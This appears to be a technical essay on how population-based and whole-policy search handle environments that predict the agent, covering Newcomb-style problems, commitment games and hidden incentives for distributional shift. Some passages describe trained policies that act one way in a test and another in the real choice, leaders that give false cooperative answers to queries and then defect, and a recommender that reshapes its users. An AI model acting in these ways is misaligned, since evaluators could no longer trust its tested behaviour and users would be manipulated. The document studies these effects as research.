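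### Candidates that mix

Many searches vary the probability of one-boxing instead of choosing between two pure types. Suppose the predictor draws a separate sample from the candidate's policy and reads that sample correctly with probability q. The weight w on the candidate's own policy is then 2q − 1. As before, a search that ranks single plays favours one-boxing only if w exceeds M, the probability that two candidates' boxes are both full or both empty.

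A pure one-boxer and a pure two-boxer have matching boxes with probability 2q(1 − q), which again gives the condition q² > ½. Two similar candidates near p = ½ have matching boxes half the time, so q must exceed 0.75. Near p = 1, the matching probability M is q² + (1 − q)², which is larger than 2q − 1 for any imperfect predictor, so a rank-based search with closely spaced candidates can't settle at pure one-boxing if each candidate plays only once. When q = 0.9, the search settles at about p = 0.98 if it starts above p = 0.02. When q = 0.8, it settles at about p = 0.87 if it starts above p = 0.13. If it starts below these thresholds, it drifts to two-boxing.

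Below q = 0.75, the search drifts to two-boxing from any mixed starting point. With a predictor accuracy of 0.72, for example, one-boxers would win a contest between pure types, but a gradual search would end at two-boxing.

### Averaging over trials

Averaging several trials before ranking brings the search closer to the expected-return rule. If each candidate plays k trials, with k below 1,000, and the search ranks candidates by their totals, the candidate with more full boxes ranks higher, because k transparent boxes are worth less than one full box. If two candidates have the same number of full boxes, the two-boxer ranks higher.

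A one-boxer finds a full box when the predictor is right about it, and a two-boxer does when the predictor is wrong. So the one-boxer wins exactly when the predictor is right in more than half of the 2k trials. With evenly spaced ranks, the accuracy needed for one-boxing falls from 0.707 with one trial to 0.614 with two, 0.525 with ten and just under 0.51 with 25. With many more trials, it approaches 0.5005.

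With truncation selection, how much extra trials help depends on where the cut falls. If the search keeps the best 20%, favoring one-boxing requires a predictor accuracy of 0.8 with one trial, 0.553 with two, and 0.585 with three. The requirement rises at three trials because too few candidates find three full boxes to fill all the places. The remaining places go to two-boxers who found two full boxes, because they outrank one-boxers who also found two.

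These figures show when the search moves the right way on average, but detecting the advantage reliably takes far more trials. At q = 0.51, one-boxers earn 510 on average and two-boxers 491, a gap of 19. Single returns have a standard deviation of about 500, so with n trials per type the standard error of the gap is 500√(2/n). Setting the gap equal to two standard errors gives n ≈ 5,500.

| Accuracy q | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers | Trials per type for a gap of two standard errors |
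|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 101 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 750 | 251 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 401 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 550 | 451 | 200 |
| 0.51 | 510 | 491 | 5,500 |
| 0.501 | 501 | 500 | 2 million |

A search that uses raw returns can spread these trials over many candidates and generations, because each update averages across them. A rank-based search has to test each candidate repeatedly. With a budget of one million evaluations and 100 candidates per generation, it can run 10,000 generations with one trial per candidate, but only 400 with 25 trials per candidate.

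Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, argue that such repetition is often a poor use of a fixed budget. The number of trials needed to reliably order two candidates grows with the variance of their scores divided by the square of the gap between their average scores, and the gaps are usually smallest near the selection cutoff. They instead evaluate each candidate about once and weight it by an estimate of the average rank-based weight it would get over many noisy rankings. Under truncation selection, this average is proportional to the candidate's chance of making the cut. A version that uses this method only when rankings are unreliable won 79% of comparisons against five-fold repetition, 86% against ten-fold repetition, and 54% against CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, run without repetition.

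This advice can fail in a predictor environment. Wang and Lu prove that using the exact average weights leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces the scatter around it. If the expected update points towards two-boxing, their method follows it more steadily. It points that way at q = 0.75 with equal numbers of both types and the best 20% kept, because a two-boxer then has a 25% chance of being kept and a one-boxer 15%. Repeated trials are worth running here because they change the direction of the expected update.

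A larger population can't replace repeated trials of each candidate. Ollivier and colleagues show that noise affects a rank-based search even with infinitely many candidates, because the search follows the average weight each candidate receives across its noisy returns. They also distinguish averaging the weights from averaging the ranks before applying the weights, though the two give the same result when the ranks are evenly spaced. Ranking each trial separately and then averaging the ranks would therefore still require q² to exceed ½, so the search has to average each candidate's returns before ranking the candidates.

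In simulation, the experimenter may be able to remove the noise from the prediction without any extra trials. If they can calculate the probability c that the predictor fills the box, they can give the candidate 1000c instead of drawing the box's contents at random.

### Noisy reading of the parameters

A predictor can also make a numerical error when it reads a candidate's parameters. Suppose the threshold predictor reads the log-odds of one-boxing, θ, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation τ, and fills the box if its reading is above 0. A candidate at θ then finds a full box with probability Φ(θ/τ). The error turns the jump at the threshold into a slope, because candidates below the threshold now sometimes get a full box, though less often the further below they are.

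The candidate's position differs from the centre μ by a Gaussian perturbation with standard deviation σ, and the reading error adds a second, independent one. Their sum is Gaussian with standard deviation

s = √(σ² + τ²).

The slope of the average return is therefore the same as before, except that s replaces σ in the gain:

1000φ(μ/s)/s − E[p(1 − p)].

With μ = −3, σ = 0.1 and τ = 1, s is 1.005. The gain is 4.61 and the loss on the transparent box is 0.045, which gives a slope of +4.57. With an exact predictor and the same σ, the slope was −0.045. So an inexact predictor can help a search with small perturbations get started.

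| σ | τ | Slope at μ = −3 | Evaluations for a slope of two standard errors | p where a search above the threshold settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.045 | Wrong direction | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1 | +4.57 | 30,000 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | +4.37 | 3,000 | 0.99 |

The table assumes raw returns. The second and third rows have nearly the same slope, but the second needs about ten times as many evaluations. With large perturbations and exact reading, every candidate that finds a full box lies beyond the threshold. With small perturbations and noisy reading, a full box usually results from a lucky reading error. More than a third of the candidates that find one are closer to two-boxing than the centre is, so each full box gives little information about which way to move. If the experimenter can reward each candidate according to the probability Φ(θ/τ), this noise disappears, and a single mirrored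 pair gives the right direction.

The reading error also keeps the optimal policy further above the threshold, because a policy close to the threshold would often get an empty box. Bell and colleagues show that an optimal policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the policy, as it does here. With τ = 1, the optimal policy one-boxes about 99% of the time.

Whether a given error helps depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the slope at μ = −3 is still negative (about −0.18) when τ = 1, but positive when τ = 3.

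Rank shaping doesn't benefit in the same way. At μ = −3 with σ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the opaque box is empty for both candidates in more than 99% of comparisons. The candidate that takes the transparent box more often usually ranks higher, so the search still moves towards two-boxing.

When the predictor is part of a simulation, the experimenter can add reading error to make the threshold easier to find without larger perturbations. The experimenter then has to test the final policy against the original predictor. Further training with exact reading would let the search drift back towards the threshold and lose most of the policy's margin.

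### Predictors that judge a proxy

Averaging over trials corrects for the predictor's errors only if they are independent from one trial to the next. If the predictor mistakes the same two-boxer for a one-boxer in every trial, that candidate averages 1001 however many trials are run, and more trials make the search more likely to select it. If something in the candidate's parameters causes the error, its offspring can inherit it.

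The predictor makes such errors when it judges a proxy, something that usually accompanies the real choice. Bell and colleagues observe that people generally work from simplified models of an autonomous car's policy, even when more detailed models are available. A predictor might likewise watch the agent in a test and assume that it will behave the same way when real money is at stake.

Let a be the probability that the policy one-boxes in the test and b the probability that it one-boxes in the real choice. If the predictor fills the box with probability a, the expected return is

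1000a + 1 − b.

If separate parameters control a and b, the highest return is 1001, reached when a = 1 and b = 0. The policy then one-boxes only in the test, so the predictor is wrong every time. The predictor may have been highly accurate on earlier policies, in which a and b happened to agree. The search removes that agreement because two-boxing in the real choice adds 1 to the return without affecting the prediction.

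Any change to the parameters raises the expected return, however large the prize, if it makes two-boxing more likely in the real choice without making the predictor less likely to fill the box. A search on expected returns therefore selects for whatever makes the predictor more likely to fill the box, and separately for two-boxing in the real choice.

The search raises a much faster than it lowers b. If each probability is a logistic function of its own parameter and starts at ½, a search that follows the exact slope of the raw return has lowered b only to 0.44 by the time a reaches 0.999. The return is then almost at its maximum, so the search may appear to have finished, although two-boxing in the real choice has become only slightly more common. Z-scoring speeds up the later fall in b, because once almost every box is full, the small differences in return that it enlarges come mostly from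 b.

The result changes if the same parameters control both situations. If a and b always equal p, the return is 1 + 999p, and the best policy one-boxes in both. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) argues for one-boxing on similar grounds. It claims that a rational person's mental states are coherent over time, which links the final choice to what the predictor foresaw. It compares a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left. Shared parameters provide such a link in a trained policy, but a search can weaken it if the parameters allow a and b to differ.

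Most networks share some parameters between the two situations and can still tell them apart. To see what happens then, let ∇a and ∇b be the gradients of the two probabilities. The search moves the parameters in the direction 1000∇a − ∇b, so b changes in proportion to

1000(∇a · ∇b) − |∇b|².

The first term is the effect of the prize through shared parameters, and the second is the effect of the transparent box. If the parameters are separate, the first term is 0 and b falls from the start. If they overlap, b can rise while the search is still raising a. But as a approaches 1, ∇a shrinks towards 0, so the first term fades and b begins to fall.

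Partial sharing delays the separation between a and b but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a and b are logistic functions of two weighted sums of the parameters, and the two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of ½. If both probabilities start at ½ and the search follows the exact slope, b climbs to about 0.99, then falls slowly towards two-boxing while a stays close to 1. Stopping the search at the peak would produce a policy that nearly always one-boxes, but a longer run with the same settings would produce one that two-boxes.

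The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it as uncontroversial that an agent who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. In a search, one-boxing in the test works as such a commitment only if the policy cannot act differently in the real choice. The experimenter can guarantee this for a policy without memory by giving it exactly the same input both times. Because the parameters are also the same, the action probabilities are the same, so a equals b. If the policy can detect any difference, such as different wording or a date, the search can make a and b differ.

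## Adding selection to a gradient learner: population-based training

Population-based training also compares complete policies, but only at intervals. Between comparisons, each policy learns by ordinary gradient steps. In a predictor environment, the comparisons can favour one-boxing while the gradient steps favour two-boxing, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Developers can create this conflict unintentionally, because they usually adopt the method to tune learning rates.

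### How the method works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate. Several learners train in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters. In the version with truncation selection, each learner repeats four steps:

1. It trains by gradient descent for a number of steps, called the interval.
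2. It measures its performance, for example as its average return over the last ten episodes.
3. If it ranks in the bottom 20% of the population, it copies the weights and hyperparameters of a learner picked at random from the top 20%.
4. If it has copied another learner, it multiplies each new hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.

Gradient training is the inner loop, and selection is the outer loop. On three-dimensional navigation tasks, 40 learners reached 106% of human performance with population-based training and 93% with random search over hyperparameters. Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters gave smaller gains than copying both. Copying weights makes the outer loop a form of whole-policy search, because it spreads or removes complete policies according to their scores.

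The score in step 2 can differ from the objective that the gradient follows. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the outer loop select translation models by BLEU, a measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly. They illustrate this with two learners that try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²) from a start at x = y = 0.9. One learner's gradient acts only on x and the other's only on y, so each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. Selection rewards progress on both coordinates. When the weaker learner copies the better one every four steps and slightly changes the direction it follows, they reach the maximum.

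However, population-based training selects for short-term performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the method as greedy and notes that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much longer than it does, with better final results. Similarly, in an environment that predicts the agent, a score taken too early can miss the predictor's response.

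### Hidden and revealed incentives

In the running example, the gradient steps favour two-boxing. The outer loop favours one-boxing if each learner has its own predictor, but not if all the learners share one response, because a shared response cancels out when they are compared.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is not revealed is *hidden*. In Newcomb's problem, the incentive to one-box is present but hidden from the score-function learner. An outer loop can reveal it without changing the rewards.

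"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is about incentives that should stay hidden from a learner. For example, a news recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data that results from a learner's own behaviour, and it presents small tests in which a learner fails if it exploits such a shift. Someone who wants a search to find one-boxing would count that exploitation as a success.

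### A learner that plays against its previous action

One of these tests is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, which has the running example's payoffs on a different scale.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more reward than cooperating in the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. A fixed policy that cooperates with probability p therefore averages (p − 1)/2 per step, which rises from −½ if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates.

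The learner cannot observe its previous action. Its policy has one parameter, which a logistic function turns into the probability of defecting. The initial parameter comes from a standard normal distribution, so most learners start with a fairly even mixture of cooperating and defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, which credits each action only with the reward from its own step. The outer loop tunes the learning rate and scores each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. Unlike the original method, this version perturbs every learner's hyperparameters, whether or not that learner has copied another.

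Krueger and colleagues ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners at several selection intervals, including one step. The learners defected without the outer loop, but adding it produced high levels of cooperation when populations were large and intervals were short. They explain that large populations are more likely to contain exceptional cooperators, and that short intervals give selection more opportunities to act.

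Their settings allow a rough estimate of both effects. A learner has a 0.16% chance of starting with a cooperation probability above 95%, so at least one such learner appears in about 2% of populations of 10, 15% of populations of 100 and 80% of populations of 1,000.

For the interval, let α be the learning rate. The inner loop lowers the log-odds of cooperation by an average of

½αp(1 − p)

per step. With α = 0.1, that is 0.0125 per step at p = ½, and a learner that follows the average takes about 270 steps to fall from there to 10% cooperation. If the scores ranked the learners perfectly by p, replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth would raise the average log-odds by 0.56 standard deviations. At the initial standard deviation of 1, one such selection would outweigh about 45 inner steps. The real effect is weaker, because a single reward ranks the learners poorly and repeated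 copying reduces the spread. But the gain from selection comes once per interval, while the inner loop's effect accumulates with every step, so a longer interval favours defection.

The inner loop also has little effect on a learner that almost always cooperates. At p = 0.99, its average pull towards defection is 4% of what it is at p = ½. Selection then has less to counteract, and can reduce the pull further by favouring cooperators with low learning rates.

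### Two mechanisms and their controls

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for the cooperation. One is that the outer loop optimises over a longer time-scale. If a learner cooperates throughout an interval, its cooperation on the second-to-last step raises its score on the last step. The inner loop never credits the earlier cooperation for that higher score. But this can't explain why cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step.

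Their other explanation is that a learner's current policy is correlated with the state it encounters. A learner that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is more likely to encounter the better state. The outer loop scores the whole policy, so it includes this benefit even if the earlier action came before the interval.

One experiment tested the longer time-scale alone by replacing population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected from the payoffs, because a score-function estimate credits only actions inside its window. With T = 1, it credits an action with its own reward, which is higher for defecting. With a longer window, it also credits cooperation with the better reward that follows. In the published curves, cooperation was higher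 at T = 100 than at T = 10.

To test the correlation alone, they used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. The learner took the action with the higher estimated value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It estimated each action's value as the average of all rewards that action had received. If both states were equally common for each action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But most examples of cooperation come from periods when the learner mostly cooperates, which makes cooperation look better than it is in any single step. The same happens in Newcomb's problem when a learner is still changing its policy.

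In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time and both estimates stayed near −0.07. The average reward over a run is a weighted average of the two estimates, so it must also have been about −0.07. Setting (p − 1)/2 equal to −0.07 gives p = 0.86, which agrees with the reported cooperation rate of 80 to 90%. In the other runs, the learner always defected except when it acted randomly, and its estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

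To produce cooperative runs, Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of earning −½ for defecting after defection, and set the first state to cooperation. Without an initialization of this kind, every run ended in defection. Cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but they had no proof that it would last indefinitely. The result is compatible with the theorem that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, because that theorem requires the rate of random actions to fall to zero and the policy to settle. In these runs the learner kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and its two value estimates were so close that its preferred action could keep changing.

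The Q-learning control shows that the correlation can sustain cooperation without an outer loop, but only in a minority of runs and from a favourable start. It is weaker evidence about how much the correlation contributed to cooperation during population-based training, where selection acts on many policies at once.

### Five learners with an interval of one step

The earlier five-learner example shows how selection can act on this correlation. There is no inner loop, and all five learners cooperate at first. Learner 1 then switches to defection. After every round, the learner with the best reward overwrites the one with the worst.

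| Round | Rewards of learners 1 to 5 | Selection | Defectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Learner 1 overwrites learner 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −½, ½, 0, 0, 0 | Learner 2 overwrites learner 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −½, −½, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator overwrites learner 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1, −½, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator overwrites learner 1 again | 1 |
| 5 | 0, −½, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator overwrites learner 2 | 0 |

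Krueger and colleagues describe the first two rounds and write that the cycle then repeats, but their payoff table implies otherwise. By round 3, both defectors are in environments where an earlier defection lowers their payoff to −½, so they rank below the cooperators. Defection therefore disappears instead of persisting in two learners, which supports their point more strongly than their own account does.

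In the reverse case, a single cooperator among four defectors earns −1 in its first round, and selection removes it immediately. With an interval of two steps, the same cooperator's last reward would be 0, so it would outrank the defectors, which earn −½, and spread. An interval of one step can therefore protect existing cooperation but can't start it in a population of committed defectors. This is another reason to include strong cooperators in the initial population.

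The protection also depends on how often the previous action matches the learner's present policy. If half the learners always cooperate and half always defect, selection with 20% cuts favours cooperation only when the two match more than 80% of the time, which is the same accuracy a predictor needed under truncation selection.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, a way to hide the incentive again. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of the learner that replaces it in that copy.

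The outcome of the example reverses if the five learners rotate after every round, with learner 1 moving to the second copy, learner 2 to the third, and so on, and learner 5 moving to the first.

| Round | Rewards of learners 1 to 5 | Defectors after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | ½, ½, 0, 0, −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −½, ½, 0, 0, −½ | 3 |
| 4 | −½, ½, 0, −1, −½ | 4 |
| 5 | −½, ½, 0, −½, −½ | 4 |
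| 6 | −½, ½, −1, −½, −½ | 5 |

In round 2, learner 5 cooperates in the copy where learner 1 has just defected. It earns −1, and a defector overwrites it. The same happens to the other cooperators in rounds 4 and 6. The defectors' average reward falls as they spread, but selection depends only on how the learners' rewards compare.

In the experiments, context swapping brought cooperation close to the level without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Chance may partly explain this, since selection overwrites two of the ten learners at every step and a few policies can quickly take over. Context swapping also kept the Q-learners from cooperating more than half the time in any run.

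Someone who wants population-based training to select for one-boxing should therefore avoid this kind of rotation. It can happen by accident if a scheduler sends each learner to whichever copy of the environment is free and the copies keep their state.

### Prediction and recommendation

The same effect appeared in a supervised prediction task, where the learner takes no explicit action. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the most accurate prediction at any moment is 0 for both. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance 0 if the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5, and variance σ² otherwise.

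Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the current squared error by about 0.25 on average and lowers the next one by σ², so it reduces total error in the long run if σ² exceeds 0.25. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. It responds only to the current error and pulls the prediction back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues found that learners without an outer loop kept making the accurate prediction. Population-based training with large populations often selected predictions that were less accurate on the current target but made the next one easier. Context swapping again removed most of the effect.

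The third experiment uses a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current user will choose and puts one at the top of the page. Users become more loyal to the service if the top article interests them, so the mix of users changes over time. Seeing an article also makes that type of user more interested in similar ones. The recommender can therefore become more accurate either by learning what users like or by changing which users come and what they like.

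Here the outer loop tuned no hyperparameters and only copied weights among 20 learners every 10 steps, using accuracy as the score. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without selection, using the same random seeds for both. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service.

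Faster change could be a side effect of faster learning, because an accurate recommender is better at choosing articles that keep particular users. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more change above it. Faster learning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the comparison pools all trials, learners and time steps, so it doesn't show how much of the extra accuracy came from changing the users.

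In this environment, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users under population-based training, and without selection it mainly hampered learning. The 20 copies start with the same users but develop differently, so the best recommendation in one copy can be wrong in another. Swapping therefore keeps changing each recommender's task. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every copy has the same payoff table and only two states, so a policy works equally well in any of them.

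### How far a past action can stand in for a predictor

For a fixed policy, the previous action is a separate random draw from the same probabilities as the current one, so a predictor that runs a copy of the agent with fresh random numbers gives the same average return. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how selection would behave with a predictor that samples each learner's behaviour and keeps a separate record for each.

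They are weaker evidence about other predictors. An environment that records only one action can't respond to whether the policy's probabilities cross a threshold, make errors in reading its parameters, or evaluate it by a proxy. The previous action also predicts the current one poorly when the policy is uncertain. If the policy takes one of two actions with probability p, the previous and current actions match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = ½.

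The causal structure also differs from that of Newcomb's problem. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, so an ordinary learner has reason to cooperate if its discount factor is above ½. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has already filled the box, so no discount factor gives the learner this reason to one-box. Cooperation in these experiments could therefore reflect either a disposition to give up reward now for more later or a disposition to one-box. The two are the same for a one-parameter policy that receives no observations, but a large network that can distinguish the situations could learn one without the other.

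### Dates and later work

An early version of the study, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj, Legg and Leike, appeared at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. Krueger and colleagues released the longer version in September 2020. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger later published code for replicating parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment, but nobody appears to have published results from an independent replication or run a version with a large language model.

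Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners trained against themselves can learn to cooperate under broad conditions. They learn Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, a policy that repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Pavlov depends on the previous round, which the learner in the 2020 experiments could not observe. The proof shows that simple learners can learn to cooperate without an outer loop, but it covers a two-player game rather than a learner facing its own past.

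*Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems could come to favour outcomes beyond their current training episode, extends the argument to selection by people. Engineers who tune hyperparameters compare finished training runs and keep the settings that worked best, which the essay treats as an informal outer loop. This loop is probably weak, because engineers compare fewer learners and select less often than population-based training does. The essay leaves open whether the selection is strong enough to change a model's disposition and suggests testing it. In an environment with a predictor, the test would have to record how each run's score depended on the predictor's response, because an engineer who keeps the highest-scoring run also selects for that response.

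## Training for commitments

Whole-policy search can select one-boxing, even though the agent gives up the transparent box, and it can select other commitments in the same way. A commitment here is a disposition to do something in a particular situation, such as pay a debt or refuse a threat, even though doing so leaves the agent worse off at that moment. The disposition benefits the agent only because someone else predicts the action.

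Let x be the probability that a policy pays when the situation arises. As in Newcomb's problem, a score-function learner's updates reflect only the cost of paying in that situation, while a search over whole policies also accounts for the effect of x on the predictor's response.

In the three cases below, every candidate has its own predictor. The figures follow directly from the payoffs.

### Paying the driver

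In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a traveller is stranded in the desert without money. A driver offers a lift to town only if they predict that the traveller will pay 100 on arrival. Suppose the rescue is worth 10,000 to the traveller. Once in town, the traveller is already safe and gains nothing by paying.

If the driver makes a separate draw from the policy, the traveller gets a lift with probability x and then pays with probability x. The expected return is

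x(10,000 − 100x),

which rises all the way from 0 at x = 0 to 9,900 at x = 1. At x = ½, the slope with respect to the log-odds of paying is +2,475. The score-function gradient there is −12.5, because it includes only the cost of paying in town.

Suppose the driver judges each traveller's type correctly with probability q. Travellers who always pay earn 9,900q on average, and those who never pay earn 10,000(1 − q), so paying has the higher expected return when q exceeds 0.503. A search that ranks single trials favours paying only if the driver is more accurate than this. A payer outranks a refuser if the driver judges both correctly, which has probability q². The refuser outranks the payer whenever the driver misjudges the refuser, which has probability 1 − q. Otherwise both stay in the desert and tie. The search therefore favours paying only if q² exceeds 1 − q, or q > 0.618.

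### Refusing a blackmailer

A blackmailer demands 100 from an agent and will cause damage of 1,000 if the agent refuses. The blackmailer threatens only agents that seem likely to pay. Once threatened, an agent loses 900 more by refusing than by paying, but an agent whose policy is always to refuse is never threatened.

If the blackmailer makes a separate draw from the policy, the threat arrives with probability x, and the expected return is

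−x[100x + 1,000(1 − x)] = −1,000x + 900x².

The return is 0 for a policy that always refuses and −100 for one that always pays, but it is lowest in between, at x = 0.56. A search that follows the slope therefore moves towards refusing from x = 0.5 but towards paying from x = 0.7, because policies that attract threats do better if they pay more reliably. A genetic algorithm with a widely spread first generation can avoid this problem, as it can with the predictor that takes the majority of three samples. The problem disappears if the damage is no more than twice the demand, because the return then always falls as x rises.

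The blackmailer's accuracy matters much more than the driver's. If the blackmailer judges each type correctly with probability q, payers lose 100q on average and refusers lose 1,000(1 − q), so refusing is better only when q exceeds 0.909. If the blackmailer threatens everyone, the search favors policies that pay.

Ranking candidates on single trials makes the search favour refusing too much. A refuser outranks a payer with probability q² and ranks below with probability 1 − q, so ranking favours refusing when q is above 0.618, the same threshold as before. At q = 0.8, it favours refusing even though refusers lose 200 on average and payers lose 80. This happens because a rare loss of 1,000 counts the same as a loss of 100 when both put the candidate below its rival.

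### Paying in counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails can no longer win anything by paying.

A policy that always pays earns ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 on average, and a policy that always refuses earns 0. With raw returns, the search moves towards paying. The score-function gradient favours refusing because the agent makes no choice on heads, and no action therefore receives credit for the prize.

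Rank shaping on single tosses favours neither paying nor refusing if the predictor is always right. A payer gets 10,000 on heads and ranks above every refuser, but gets −100 on tails and ranks below every refuser. The two outcomes are equally likely, so they cancel, whatever the size of the prize. If all candidates in a generation share one toss, that toss determines which policy is favoured, and the search swings back and forth without a trend. Even small prediction errors make rank shaping favour refusing. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, a payer ranks above a refuser in 43% of comparisons and below in 50%.

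Truncation selection does push towards paying if it keeps fewer than half of the candidates, because the payers who got heads rank highest. But it would do the same if the prize were 50, even though paying would then lose 25 on average.

The remedy is to have each candidate play once on heads and once on tails, then rank candidates by total score. With an accurate predictor, payers then always score 9,900 and refusers 0. If the experimenter cannot set the coin, each candidate can play several random tosses instead. One head outweighs up to 99 tails, so with five tosses a payer ranks below a refuser only when all five come up tails, which happens about 3% of the time.

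| Case | Commitment | Cost at the moment of choice | Accuracy needed with raw returns | Accuracy needed with ranks on single trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay the driver | 100 | 0.503 | 0.618 |
| Blackmail | Refuse | 900 | 0.909 | 0.618 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | 100 | 0.505 | None is enough; perfect accuracy gives no push |

### When an untested commitment drifts

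A policy that pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has to pay in almost every evaluation, and one that accepts counterfactual mugging has to pay in about half. A policy that refuses blackmail may never be blackmailed, in which case its commitment to refuse affects the return only through the blackmailer's prediction.

That connection is enough if the blackmailer reads the policy. The slope of the return with respect to the log-odds of paying is −43 at x = 0.05 but only −1 at x = 0.001. Selection therefore hardly acts on a firm commitment but grows stronger as the commitment weakens, which limits the drift.

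Suppose instead that the blackmailer learns only from past play, and threatens only agents that have paid before. A policy that has never been threatened has never paid, so its return is the same whether x is 0.001 or 0.3. The parameters that control refusal then drift at random while the search improves other behaviour. Under the earlier formula for random drift, 1,000 updates with 30 candidates and a learning rate of half the noise scale typically move the log-odds of paying by 2.9 times their spread among the candidates. If that spread is 1, a policy that would pay 5% of the time if threatened could end up paying about half the time. If it is 0.01, the drift is negligible.

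Occasional test threats can restore the selection pressure for refusing if the evaluation is long enough. A refuser loses 1,000 when the blackmailer tests it, and then the threats stop. A payer loses 100 in the test and 100 in every later round, so refusing does better only if more than nine rounds follow. The blackmailer must also keep a separate record for each candidate. If it pools the records, it responds to every candidate in the same way, so its response doesn't affect how they compare and the search selects for paying.

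Game theorists call a player who commits first the leader and a player who responds the follower. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a player is a leader only if the follower can observe its policy. In one of the paper's examples, commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5, but the leader must commit to a random mixture, and the best mixture is fragile because it lies exactly where the follower is indifferent between two replies. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) considers a follower that sees only a limited number of the leader's plays and responds to an estimate of the mixture. If the follower switches replies when it estimates an action's probability at ½, and the leader plays that action with probability 0.6, the estimate falls on the wrong side of ½ about 15% of the time after 25 observed plays and about 2% after 100. A search with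 such a follower therefore has to learn how far to keep the mixture from the point of indifference, as well as what to commit to.

A follower can also query the leader's policy to find out how it would act, but this works only if the policy cannot distinguish a query from the real choice. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) tested this in a game of cooperation and defection, with a follower that had already learned to respond to all eight deterministic leader policies. Leaders that could distinguish queries from the game gave cooperative answers, which made the follower cooperate, and then defected. They earned 0 per round, while leaders without that information earned −0.8. Because the higher return came from false answers, selecting by return alone would have favored the leaders that made no commitment.

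### Followers that learn: The Good Shepherd

The predictors so far form a judgement of the policy and act on it. Many followers instead adapt by trial and error. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained a leader, which they call the mechanism, against followers of this kind, which they call participants. Training consists of two nested loops:

1. Draw a new participant with random parameters.
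2. Let it play against a fixed mechanism and improve its own return by gradient ascent, for 50 steps in the matrix games.
3. Add up the mechanism's returns over all those steps.
4. Update the mechanism to raise that total, and start again with a new participant.

The participant learns against only one mechanism, so its response is specific to that mechanism. The total also includes the early steps, when the participant has hardly adapted, so mechanisms that the participant adapts to quickly score higher.

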